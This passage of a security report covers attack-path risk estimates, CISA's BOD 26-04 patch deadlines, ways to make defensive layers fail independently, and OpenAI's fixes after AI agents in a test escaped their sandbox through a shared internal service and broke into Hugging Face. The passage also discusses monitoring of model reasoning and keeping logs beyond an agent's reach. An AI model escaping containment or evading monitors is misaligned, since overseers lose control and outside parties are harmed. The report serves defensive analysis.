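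| Route | Way in | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaw in the remote-access login (severity 9.8; 30%) | Old password on the backup server (no score; 50%) |
| 2 | Flaw in the document reader (8.1; 20%) | Flaw in the label server (5.4; 50%) |
| 3 | Dispatcher's account without a phone code (no score; 20%) | The same label server |
| 4 | Customs broker's forgotten account (no score; 20%) | The same label server |

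We assume that the ways in succeed or fail independently, and that the label-server flaw works either for everyone who reaches it or for nobody. The chance that an attacker gets through on route 1 is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. The chance that at least one of the other three routes succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 24 per cent. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.85 × 0.756, or about 36 per cent.

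Repairing the login flaw, which has the highest score, leaves a risk of 24 per cent. Repairing the label server leaves 15 per cent, even though its flaw is rated medium and Tarn's rules allow ninety days to repair it. Repairing both would close every route on the map.

Repairing the login would remove more risk than repairing the label server if the chance of an attack through the login flaw were above about 49 per cent, as it might be once criminals were using the flaw widely. The map is useful because it lets the engineers compare the two repairs, which they couldn't do from the scores.

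### What the map leaves out

The estimate of 15 per cent assumes that the map is complete. If a forgotten scanning machine also holds the database password stored on the label server, an intruder can use that machine instead, and repairing the label server achieves much less. Zapier's engineers would have had trouble mapping the route that researchers found, because it crossed five systems and nobody was responsible for all of it. Maps also omit zero-days, which are by definition unknown to the people who could fix them.

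Attackers also respond to repairs. Those who would have tried the label server may put more effort into the remote-access login, so the true risk after the repair would probably be somewhat above 15 per cent.

The number of routes also grows quickly. If an intruder must pass five layers and has three choices at each, there are 3⁵, or 243, routes. With ten choices at each, there are 100,000. Software can find the points that routes share in a simple map without listing every route, but someone still has to supply accurate facts about permissions and connections, which change every week. A partial map is still useful if Tarn starts from its few most valuable systems and works backwards. One easy way to allow for unknown flaws is to mark a machine as breached, whether or not it has a known weakness, and see what an intruder could reach from there.

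### CISA's deadlines

BOD 26-04, which CISA issued in June 2026, uses four yes-or-no questions to assess each flaw: is the affected system exposed to the internet, is the flaw listed in the catalogue, can an attack be automated, and would it give the attacker total control? CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all sixteen combinations of answers, which reduce to a few rules.

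| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Four | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Three | 3 days, plus a check for intruders if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue; 60 if the machine is exposed or attackers can automate the attack; next major upgrade if the flaw only gives total control |
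| None | Next major upgrade |

None of the questions covers whether a flaw could complete a chain. Tarn's label server is not exposed to the internet. If its flaw gave total control but was hard to automate and not yet in the catalogue, a federal agency in Tarn's position could leave it until the next major upgrade, even though three routes depended on it. For Fragnesia, the Linux flaw that attackers combined with PHP2Shell, the urgent deadline came only after that attack. CISA then listed the flaw, and Help Net Security reports that agencies had three days, until 31 October, to repair it and check for intruders.

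The directive does handle one of Tarn's mistakes well. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can lengthen a deadline by taking a machine off the internet, but it must keep identifying which of its machines outsiders can reach. If someone reconnects the machine, the shorter deadline should return. Tarn's form didn't link the exception to the state of the sandbox.

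The three-day deadline applies to few flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1 per cent of flaws fell under it and 60 per cent could wait until the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, thought agencies could manage it. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

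Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, but CISA was already setting deadlines of only a few days before that date arrived. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, describes one such order, published on the Tuesday before the deadline. The order shows that CISA is using the rule, but not that agencies are meeting it. The audit of the earlier cloud directive is a reason to wait for compliance figures before assuming that they are.

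### Making layers fail separately

Organisations can also make their layers less alike. Using different mechanisms seems to help most, based on Yang's pairing of an AI judge with a list of rules. Adding a second AI judge from another company hardly helped.

Buying from different suppliers is more useful against a flaw in one product, such as the PHP flaw that left both a firewall and the server that managed it open to the same exploit. But products with different names may contain the same component, so a buyer should ask which components each one contains.

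Separate credentials stop an intruder from using one stolen password on several layers. They are particularly important for monitoring, which an intruder with administrator access could otherwise switch off. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs made by the system that an agent acts on and keeping them out of the agent's reach. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound because an agent can't easily alter a record it never controls.

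Having a different team own each layer makes it less likely that one team's mistake or deadline will weaken every layer, but it also makes dependencies harder to see, as at Zapier. Tarn could keep its separate teams but require the sandbox team to approve any exception that relies on the sandbox, and to tell the exception's owner before changing the sandbox.

Each of these measures adds products, accounts or meetings, and the extra complexity can create new weaknesses, as Sagan warned. Before adding a layer, Tarn could list what each existing layer depends on, such as passwords, network connections, administrators and log storage. Anything that several layers depend on is a possible common cause of failure. Engineers can then switch it off in a test copy of the system and see which layers stop working.

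They also need to count joint failures. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack 1 per cent of the time. In 100 test attacks, Tarn would expect one joint miss, so two or three would prove little. In 1,000 it would expect ten, and fifty would be clear evidence of a shared weakness. The test attacks have to include new methods, or the count will cover only the weaknesses that Tarn already knows about.

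### OpenAI's repairs so far

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack. In its August report, the company committed to "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" and to regular testing by its own models. It also noted that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, which is how Tarn's sandbox failed. It described some measures as working and others as unfinished.

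| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster | Described as in use for high-risk work |
| Isolating or replacing shared services that could offer a way out | Under way |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | Extended to training and tests of the most advanced models, with all work involving tools as the goal |
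| Pausing if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Expected of the staff who receive the alert |
| Stopping a test automatically if nobody responds | In development |
| Rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop or restart work | In development |
| Continuous attacks by AI testers | First assessments under way |

The two network barriers address the cause of the July escape, in which one internal service provided a way around several protections at once. They will be independent only if no other service, administrator or credential can get around both. The unfinished rules on escalation matter just as much, because nobody stopped the test in June.

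OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company ran the check on an incident it already understood and doesn't say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The weakened monitoring it disclosed in October also suggests that the monitors still needed better protection.

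The October practices include a useful check for such claims. Before restarting, an operator should replay the incident and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it. An outside evaluator could repeat the replay and add harmless runs to measure false alarms. The evaluator could also compare the log of severe alerts with the log of pauses to see how often staff stopped the work when they weren't sure.
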